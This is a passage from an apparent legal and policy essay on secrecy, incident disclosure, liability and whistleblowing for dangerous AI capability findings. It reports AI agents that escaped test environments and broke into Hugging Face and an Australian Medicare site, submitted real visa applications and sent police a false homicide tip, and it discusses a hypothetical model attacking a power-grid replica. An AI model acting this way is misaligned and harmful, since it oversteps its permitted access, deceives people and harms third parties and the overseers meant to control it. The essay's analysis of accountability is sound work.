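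Mark and Scher doubt that a general fear of advanced AI would be enough. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in 2025 they could point to no comparable destruction by AI. AI agents have since broken into real companies, which gives the government better evidence that models can cause harm, but those break-ins fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

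The government would have a stronger case for banning publication of the power-grid finding than of most AI research, but only for part of the finding. If the developer published the exact steps of the attack while utilities were still running the faulty software, a criminal could follow them that night and people could die. A judge might well forbid publishing the steps until the utilities had fixed their breakers, after which the danger would no longer be immediate. A ban on revealing that the model had taken over a replica would be much harder to justify, because an attacker could do little with that fact alone.

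The government may have a better legal chance of delaying a dangerous model's release than of silencing the people who tested it. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads as a message. Even if courts decided that weights were protected, a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, made prompt decisions, allowed appeals to a judge and put the burden of justifying each refusal on the government.

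Enforcement would be difficult even if a court approved the scheme. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials as well as knowledge, while AI research requires computers, and Mark and Scher expect it to need less specialised hardware over time. Prosecutors also hesitate to bring cases over leaks because a public trial may reveal more secrets, and agencies often prefer to discipline leakers themselves.

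### Can a company agree to secrecy?

A contract avoids much of the constitutional problem, because the company has agreed to stay silent. Courts have enforced such promises. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though it did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

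Snepp learned his secrets from the government, while a developer would be promising to hide something it had discovered itself. An agreement that protected the NSA's test questions would resemble Snepp's. One that stopped the developer from ever mentioning its own power-grid test would go further, and a court would have more reason to question it.

In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a promise of silence in *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore*. The city had settled a woman's claim of police misconduct on the condition that she not speak about the case, then withheld half her money when she did. The court held that the public's interest in hearing such criticism outweighed the city's interest in preventing it. A government trying to prevent attacks on the power grid would have a much better reason for secrecy than Baltimore had. But if it wanted silence mainly because CIA or CAISI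 officials had ignored a warning, the case would look more like Baltimore's.

The company must also have a real choice. After Anthropic was forced to suspend its models in June, another developer might sign a secrecy agreement for fear of the same treatment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to coerce private parties into suppressing speech. A developer that signed under a threat could try to use that ruling to escape the agreement, but it would first have to prove that officials had threatened it rather than just bargained hard.

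Even a valid contract binds only those who agree to it. The developer's employees would need their own agreements, and the contract would not bind a rival that found the same attack or a journalist who received the test logs. The government could still ask a court to stop a newspaper from publishing, but it would face the same test as in the Pentagon Papers case.

A promise of secrecy does not by itself make information classified. If the company broke an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the government could sue for breach or stop working with it. But a contract might give the government ownership of the test results. Officials could then classify them under the general order, and an employee who disclosed them could face prosecution. The ownership clause may therefore matter more to a developer than the confidentiality clause. Outsiders cannot check what the current testing agreements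 provide, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies need not reveal whether they took part in the voluntary reviews.

### Life with a classified finding

If the developer runs the power-grid test under a contract and the government classifies the result, the company needs a facility clearance to keep a copy. Getting one involves a government sponsor and a review of foreign ownership and influence. Each employee who sees the result needs a personal clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know it for their work. Normally only US citizens qualify for a clearance, and AI laboratories employ many people from abroad, so the engineer who best understands the model might be unable to read the report on it.

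The company would also have to keep the result on approved computers. That would make it harder to train a safeguard against the attack, since developers normally do such work on large commercial systems. The NNSA's less sensitive list of warning signs avoided this problem, but the government has to produce such a list for each danger.

Anyone who summarises classified information must carry over its markings, so a board paper describing the attack would need the same protection. The company would also have to leave the attack out of the public report that accompanies the model. It could probably still publish results from its own separate tests, but cautious lawyers would want the government to review them first, in case they revealed something from the classified work.

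Warning customers would be especially difficult. Some large utilities have cleared staff, but the technician who has to update the breakers probably has no clearance, and the executive who must approve the cost may not either. In an emergency, an agency head can share classified information with uncleared people when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but the developer cannot make that decision. Officials could also issue an unclassified warning that told utilities to install an update by a certain date without explaining the attack. This might be enough for a well-run utility, but others may put off an expensive shutdown if they don't know why it is urgent.

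Foreign utilities may use the same breakers, but the developer could not warn them without permission from the US government. It would also need permission to brief Britain's AI Security Institute, even though Britain is a close ally. The conflict would be more direct if the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice, because the finding would belong in its report to the AI Office. If the US government refused permission, the developer would have to send an incomplete report, delay the European release or break American secrecy law.

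## What do the public and injured parties gain and lose?

Secrecy about a dangerous capability protects the public as long as attackers could use the details and nobody is ready to stop them. After that, it mainly protects the developer, and sometimes officials. Most of the delay in disclosing the AI incidents of 2026 did not give anyone time to make repairs.

### The method and the capability

If the power-grid developer published its whole test report before utilities had fixed their breakers, it would give criminals a working attack. Patients in a hospital that lost power would be worse off, and the right to sue afterwards would be poor compensation. This is a strong reason to keep the method secret. Some methods may need to stay secret permanently, because although utilities can eventually replace faulty software, nobody can quickly protect a whole population against a new pathogen.

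Others can prepare if they know that the model can attack a power grid, even if they don't know how. A hospital can test its generators, a utility can disconnect its breaker controls from the internet, and a rival developer can test its own model for the same capability before release.

Announcing only that the capability exists can still help an attacker by showing that an attempt is worth the effort. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, something that would have taken years and a fortune to find out independently. An announcement about an AI model adds less, because someone with a capable model can find out whether it can attack breakers by asking it to try. The manufacturer's name would help an attacker more, so the first announcement could leave it out.

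Both companies in the July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, disclosed the capability before the most sensitive details. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face. It gave the details of the flaw to the software's maker and publicly named the product, Artifactory, a week later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described the two weaknesses that let the attacker run code on its servers, but only after the company closed both. The company published this account within days of stopping the attack. Utilities could not act that fast, but they could disclose information in the same order.

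### How four incidents came to light

The dates below are in 2026. Two of the victims were national government agencies, so notifying them also meant notifying a government.

| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Notice to victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face to law enforcement | About 20 July, though Hugging Face had already detected the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
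| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare site, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic's agents submit 20 US visa applications, May and August | Late September | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October, by the press and Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October to the police; 9 October to the SI Force | 7 October | 9 October, by the police and Anthropic |

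Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered the company's main systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it did not know whose model was responsible.

At first, OpenAI also didn't know that its own test had led to the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes a timeline in which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI traced the escape from its own test. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

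OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion roughly ten days after it began, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Most of the delay seems to have come from poor monitoring, which OpenAI later acknowledged. An offer of immunity would not have made the company report the intrusion before noticing it.

The delay still hurt the victim, Hugging Face. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish it from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it had to run GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. Once OpenAI came forward, it gave Hugging Face access to models reserved for vetted defenders. OpenAI could also explain that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a test, which would interest customers who feared that a criminal had their data. However, OpenAI was slower to give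 a full account. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed report with OpenAI's short update.

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. An agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later and took the site offline on 15 September.

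SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's procedures were inadequate. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that on 16 September OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such events, along with six reports that did not appear to mention Medicare. The framework puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

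A slow track makes sense once the victim knows about the problem. Services Australia had time to confirm the flaw and take the site down in the two weeks after OpenAI's email. It could do neither in the four weeks before the email, because it did not know about the breach.

Officials also wanted some secrecy. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. He had a legitimate reason, since his team was still checking the logs, but his agency had also left the warning unread. The public can judge this because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the government released almost 100 pages in November.

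Anthropic was quicker to report its incidents once it had found them. Hoefer explains that Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real visa form on the State Department's website. Anthropic discovered this in late September and reported it to the SI Force on 9 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* says Anthropic's public report left out the names of the affected organisations because some of them had asked it to. The *New York Times* and a State Department spokesman supplied the missing name.

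An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. A spam filter had caught the tip before it reached investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". They published their own statement two days after Anthropic contacted them.

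In all four cases, victims, officials or journalists publicly identified the affected organisation. A confidentiality rule that bound only the officials who received a report would have left Hugging Face free to speak. A rule that also bound victims could have kept all these names secret.

### Who uses the information?

Victims need to know who harmed them before they can sue. Hugging Face knew about its losses on 13 July but could not have named a defendant. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue within two years of the hack or of discovering the damage, so a developer that stayed silent long enough might escape the claim.

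A detailed report also makes it easier to prove fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long accounts of the Hugging Face attack. In remarks quoted by Johnson, he said the result would read like an indictment with "the defendant's own confession of guilt". Hoefer adds that the details most useful for preventing the next incident, such as what engineers knew at the time, can be just as useful to a plaintiff.

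Legislators use the reports to identify what developers haven't told them. Rep. Casar's office posted a follow-up letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in its tests before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic had not addressed the question in its reply to an earlier letter. Better monitoring might have stopped the incidents if nobody had looked at the logs, but the company would have a more serious management problem if somebody had seen the traffic and ignored it. Legislators can't tell which happened from a statement that a model behaved unexpectedly.

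Insurers need to know about minor incidents as well as famous ones to set accurate prices. In a hypothetical case, an insurer knows of ten breakouts a year, which cost an average of $100,000 each, so it expects to pay $1 million. If there are really 80 breakouts and the other 70 cost $20,000 each, it should expect to pay $2.4 million. An insurer that sets its price too low because it doesn't know about these incidents gives the developer too little reason to improve its controls. A developer that hides incidents when it applies for insurance may also lose its cover, leaving victims with less money to collect.

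Outside researchers can check a company's explanation if they have the records. OpenAI arranged for two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings along with the terms of their work. Those assessments depended on OpenAI's cooperation, but Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and could reconstruct much of the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved. No one outside the company would have such a log of the power-grid test.

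### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the number is OpenAI's own count of cases, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

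The figure came from an investigation rather than mandatory incident reports, because California officials had decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta announced a subpoena at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He alleges that OpenAI still has not answered detailed questions.

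CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls California's suit the first by a state over the attacks. Florida's attorney general had already cited the attacks when he asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology had also sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

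California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and allowing agents to enter other people's systems without permission. It also alleges that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable," saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

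The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger because California courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation. Even then, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more.

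OpenAI replied that California's suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman pointed to the company's detailed technical reports, independent assessments and new disclosure framework. OpenAI has a point about incentives, because the state's case draws partly on those disclosures, and a more secretive rival would have given the state less to quote. But the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and says the true extent of its violations is unknown. If that is right, part of OpenAI's problem is that it disclosed too little.

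The kind of protection determines whether the claims would survive a deal with the federal government. In this table, "broad immunity" means an act of Congress that bars state and private claims over any incident a company has reported.

| Claim | If federal agencies waive their own penalties | If Congress grants the broad immunity | If courts cannot admit the company's report |
|---|---|---|---|
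| OpenAI misled the public | Survives | Probably survives, unless the law also covers public statements | Survives, but it is harder to prove what OpenAI knew |
| Agents entered other people's systems | Survives | Fails for reported incidents | Survives where other evidence exists |
| Unsafe testing is a public nuisance | Survives | Fails as far as it depends on reported incidents | Survives where other evidence exists |
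| The nonprofit's suit over Hugging Face | Survives | Fails if OpenAI reported the breach | Survives, with Hugging Face's records as evidence |

A use restriction would do little to hide the Hugging Face attack from a jury, because the victim has its own records and OpenAI has published a technical report. It would matter more for incidents that nobody outside the company witnessed. For example, California alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state would need OpenAI's logs to prove this, and would first have to know to ask for them. If the restriction also barred evidence the state found by following up the company's disclosure, the restriction would come close to immunity.

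The state can also act when a victim would rather not. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies worked together on the investigation, and Hugging Face may have good reasons to preserve that relationship. Members of the public who faced a risk but suffered no loss have no contract with OpenAI and usually no damages claim, so they depend on officials like Bonta. An immunity law that kept private lawsuits but blocked state enforcement would remove their main protection.

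### What happened when Congress immunised the telephone companies

Congress has already ended dozens of lawsuits against technology companies, citing national security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders federal law normally required. Telephone companies helped, and after the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, customers sued AT&T, Verizon and others for violating their privacy.

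In July 2008 Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act, which changed the main law on intelligence surveillance. It required a court to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions applied. For the Bush programme, the main condition was that the company had received a written request stating that the activity was lawful and authorised by the president. Another was that the company had not given the alleged help.

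A judge had to accept the certification if substantial evidence supported it. If the attorney general said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to review the evidence in private and could not reveal which condition applied. Customers could therefore lose their case without learning whether their telephone company had helped the government.

The act also barred states from investigating companies' assistance, demanding information about it or penalising a company for it. Officials in several states, including Maine and Vermont, had been asking companies about their role.

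Federal judge Vaughn Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. Customers could still sue the government itself, but the best-known of those suits, *Jewel v. NSA*, failed because the plaintiffs could not show with admissible evidence that the agency had collected their communications.

The public still learned a good deal, mostly from individuals rather than courts. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with documents about a secret room in San Francisco where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. The 2008 act itself required several agencies' inspectors general to review the programme, and their unclassified 2009 summary disclosed that the programme had included other intelligence activities. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court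 order for Verizon's call records and an internal history of the companies' cooperation. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records in 2015.

The telephone companies had a better argument for immunity than most AI developers would, because they had helped with a programme at the government's request after officials assured them it was legal. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to run its own hacking tests. A developer would be closer to the telephone companies' position if officials asked it to run a dangerous test and the model escaped.

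An AI immunity law modelled on the 2008 act would probably also hide more than that act did. Millions of customers had used the telephone networks, many employees had worked on them, and journalists had exposed the programme before Congress acted, but only a few testers might know about the power-grid result. If the law ended both lawsuits and state inquiries, a required inspector general's review could be the only way for the public to learn whether the developer had been careless.

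### The state secrets privilege

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit without granting anyone immunity. Under the state secrets privilege, it may block the use of information in court if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter before claiming the privilege. Only the government can invoke it, so a developer could not use it on its own to withhold an embarrassing report.

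The leading case began with the crash of an Air Force bomber in Georgia in 1948. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the secrecy claim without reading the report, and the widows settled for about three-quarters of what a trial judge had awarded them. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and disclosed little about the secret equipment.

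A case can sometimes continue with other evidence after a court accepts the privilege. In 2006 Walker refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T because of the privilege, since the government and the company had already revealed so much that the existence of some cooperation was not really a secret. The government appealed, but Congress granted immunity before the appeals court decided.

Other plaintiffs have had their whole case dismissed. Five men who said the CIA had them flown to other countries and tortured sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary they accused of planning the flights. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five, holding that litigating it would create an unjustifiable risk of exposing secrets. The company avoided a trial even though no law gave it immunity.

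In the power-grid case, suppose the NSA had helped with the test and the government intervened in the families' lawsuit. A judge could exclude the attack steps but let the families use unclassified emails in which managers discussed the danger. The families might then prove negligence without explaining how the model opened a breaker. But if the developer could defend itself only by revealing what the NSA had told it, the judge might dismiss the whole case. Early public disclosure of the capability would help the families, because the government would find it harder to claim that the capability's existence was still a secret.

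### What may a whistleblower report?

California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, and Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has asked people with relevant information to come forward. What they may safely say depends on their job, the kind of information and who receives it.

| Person and information | Protected recipients | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's safety staff in California, with confidential information | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues | The report must concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 |
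| Anyone with a trade secret | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | The purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
| A federal employee with unclassified information | Almost anyone, including a journalist | No statute may specifically forbid the disclosure |
| An intelligence employee or contractor with classified information | An inspector general and, through secure channels, Congress's intelligence committees | The complaint must qualify as an "urgent concern" |

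SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. No incident has to occur first, so a tester who thought the company was about to release the power-grid model without safeguards could go to the attorney general, even though the company might have no duty to report.

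An engineer with a different job would have to rely on California's broader whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell the government about a suspected violation of law. The engineer would therefore have a better case if the company had lied to customers or investors about the capability. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission.

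None of these protections clearly covers an employee who calls a journalist. By contrast, the EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to violations of the AI Act, can protect someone who goes public if authorities have failed to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. However, the directive doesn't override national rules on classified information.

American federal employees can sometimes give the press information that their agency wants to keep confidential. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut protection on certain overnight flights. His agency fired him for breaking its secrecy regulation. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him because the whistleblower law excludes disclosures that a statute forbids, and his had broken only a regulation. A CAISI tester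 could rely on this case to reveal that officials had ignored a warning, but would have a weaker case if the disclosure included a developer's trade secrets, which a criminal statute protects.

Testers have far fewer options for reporting dangers when the information is classified. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, so a tester who gave a newspaper a classified power-grid report could go to prison even if the leak prevented a blackout. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies may take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head should then send it to Congress's intelligence committees within seven days.

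That process can stall, as it did in 2019, when an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint did not concern an intelligence activity and so was not an "urgent concern". Congress has since strengthened the inspector general's position, but a complaint that a private company hid its model's abilities might meet the same objection. Jay Clayton, the director who would now forward many such complaints, also chairs the SI Force, so he could be responsible for sending Congress a complaint that his own task force had suppressed a finding.

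## How could a law protect disclosure and keep developers accountable?

A law could make developers report dangerous capabilities quickly and keep those reports out of court, while leaving victims free to sue with other evidence. Companies would then risk less by reporting a hazard but could still be held liable for creating it. Whether this works would depend on details such as the deadline, the exceptions and who may see the report.

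### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

A legal duty to disclose probably suits the few most dangerous findings, with a voluntary channel for the rest. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and found roughly this division. Mandatory systems generally cover serious harm, while voluntary ones collect more of the near misses.

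Reporting requirements can change companies' behaviour as well as produce reports. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful.

Voluntary reporting depends on companies wanting to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, and NASA again received the reports, but only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because these companies compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

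Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The law would therefore have to require certain tests too. A company could not refuse to report by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which protects people but not corporations.

### Which findings should qualify?

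Most current duties begin only after someone has been harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies SB 53's clause on deceptive models as the one clear exception. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of an incident as SB 53, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

*Designing escalation criteria* suggests raising the alarm before any harm if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. The power-grid finding meets the last condition, because the developer knows the attack and the utilities know their own defences. But on the second condition, the developer could plausibly say it had no idea how likely an attack was. These conditions are meant for dangers that appear once a model is in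 use, and would be too demanding as a test for reporting laboratory results.

A better trigger would be an event the developer can observe. The law could require a report whenever a test shows that a model can carry out a listed type of attack on a realistic copy of a system in public use. The power-grid result would qualify even if nobody could estimate the chance of a blackout.

Companies exploit vague or badly drawn definitions. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that withheld documents about safety defects by denying that the problems concerned safety, though one later recalled its cars over the same problems. Some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. After states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

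Many of the 66 experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The paper recommends a common standard based on one that cybersecurity officials use to sort software flaws. The standard would rank each capability by factors such as its potential effect on the public and how easily someone could exploit it, then assign a response such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act".

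GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. This would cover a model that left the replica and reached a real utility's firewall. It would probably not cover a model that stayed inside the replica, so the law needs a separate clause for findings.

### The deadline

A short reporting deadline gives utilities more time to respond, but the first report will contain more mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest a phased reporting duty for severe incidents, with a brief notice soon after discovery and details later. The same approach would work for findings of dangerous capabilities.

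The power-grid developer might have 72 hours to send a one-page notice after its testers repeat the result, and 30 days to send a full report. If the model or the attack method had leaked, the developer might have 24 hours to send the notice instead of 72. It should also have to report before releasing the model, even if the deadline has not passed. New York and California have similar deadlines for reporting incidents.

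The law has to specify whose knowledge of a test result starts the deadline for disclosure. If the deadline starts only when the chief executive accepts the result, managers can delay by asking for another test. It would be safer to start it when the employee responsible for the test has good reason to believe the result. The company should not be penalized for an honest mistake in the first notice if it corrects the mistake promptly.

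### Who should receive the report?

Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for different designs. A pilot might admit a mistake to NASA but not to an agency that can take away the pilot's licence. It is therefore better to send the power-grid report first to an office without enforcement powers than to the FTC.

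*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gives the most detailed plan for such an office, which it calls the "coordinator". The office would take reports from developers, outside testers and whistleblowers, check how urgent each report was, and alert "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. For each type of threat, one agency would lead a standing group of defenders, so nobody would have to decide during an emergency whom to call.

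The paper suggests four options for where to house the coordinator, including DHS's cybersecurity agency and the institute that is now CAISI. It estimates that there would be between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and that 15 staff could handle them on a budget of about $8 million. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year. That would leave little time for difficult ones, so the agencies that receive the reports would have to do most of the technical work.

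In the paper's cyber example, the cybersecurity agency confirms that a developer's model is dangerous and takes the result to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Officials and the developer use the model to repair critical infrastructure. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

This good outcome depends on the utilities making the repairs, because a coordinator can tell a utility that its breakers are vulnerable but cannot install the update.

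### Protecting the report or the conduct

Congress has already protected safety reports without excusing the dangers they describe. It wanted states and local governments to identify hazardous roads, but they feared that crash victims would use the surveys to sue them. A federal law therefore keeps information collected for certain highway-safety programmes out of federal and state courts.

Ignacio Guillen's wife died in 1996 at an intersection in Washington State for which Pierce County had already sought federal safety money. He sued the county and asked for its accident records. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the federal law that keeps records collected to seek such money out of lawsuits. But it held that the law did not cover records that another agency, such as the sheriff's office, had made for its own purposes, so a family could still use those.

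A similar AI law would leave the families in the blackout to build their case from the developer's test logs, emails and engineers' recollections.

The developer's lawyers may ask for more, including a ban on evidence that someone found only because of the report. Such a ban can be very hard to apply. After Congress gave the White House aide Oliver North immunity for his testimony about the Iran-Contra affair, prosecutors convicted him with other evidence. An appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990, partly because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses. If officials warned hundreds of utilities about the breaker attack, the developer could claim that almost any later witness had learned something from its report.

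van der Merwe and colleagues suggest another approach. Legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence that a company was not negligent. The families could still argue that the developer released the model carelessly after learning of the danger. The developer would at least get some credit for looking.

Protecting the conduct goes much further than protecting the disclosure. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a broad, unconditional shield would be unwise for frontier developers. They also worry that if a shield depends on meeting set standards, companies would have less reason to exceed those standards, and safety practices could stop improving.

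A reasonable compromise would protect the report, reduce but not eliminate the government's penalty for companies that report a serious hazard on time, and leave claims for damages unchanged.

### When should a company lose its protection?

If a law lets a company that reports escape a fine or a lawsuit for its conduct, the law should exclude reckless behaviour, such as releasing the power-grid model without safeguards a week after the test. A law that protects only the report has less need of this exclusion. In such a law, the exclusion would make the protection too uncertain to encourage a report, because the company cannot know in advance whether a jury will call it reckless.

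Under any version of the law, a company that conceals a hazard by deleting test logs, leaving out the worst result or deliberately missing the deadline should lose its protection and pay more than it would have paid for the hazard itself. Kolt and colleagues would penalise negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, and would use approved auditors to help detect it.

Repetition is harder to define. Every new model may be better at hacking than the last, so a careful developer will keep reporting similar findings. The law should not punish it for that, but should withdraw penalty relief when the same failure recurs because the developer didn't make a repair it had promised.

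To discourage last-minute reports, the law could deny penalty relief to a company that knew an official, journalist or employee was about to reveal the finding. This would be fairer than denying relief whenever the government already knew about the finding, because the company may be unaware of a secret investigation. Under the fairer rule, a developer that reports in good faith a day after CAISI independently finds the same attack would keep its protection.

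### Fixing the hazard and warning others

Protection should depend on what the company does after it reports. The law could require the power-grid developer to restrict access to the model, propose safeguards and help the maker of the breaker software write a fix. The developer should warn the maker directly and let the coordinator contact the utilities, since the developer may not know which of them use the software.

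GovAI wants incident-reporting laws to require plans for fixing failures and to have officials check that companies carry them out. It also recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- sharing the lessons with other developers.

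Preserving data would help injured people as well as investigators. If the law keeps a company's disclosure report out of court but lets the company delete its logs after 30 days, injured people may have no evidence left for a lawsuit.

GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. An expiry date would suit a pilot because nobody yet knows how many more reports legal protection would produce. Congress could have the protection expire after five years unless it votes to renew it, and require an independent review in the fourth year. Reports already made should stay protected permanently. Otherwise, a developer would worry in the final year that its report could soon be used as evidence against it.

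### How to keep a secret without hiding wrongdoing

A law can give different recipients different parts of the same report. Kolt and colleagues propose such a system, called differential disclosure. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains and deploys its models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute information themselves, so a company that refused to report its findings would not receive its rivals' findings.

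Governments would know who sent each report, while other recipients might get a version without the developer's name. If reporting were voluntary, developers could also pay a deposit when they joined and gradually earn it back by taking part in good faith. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also based, so the plan partly reflects what a developer might accept.

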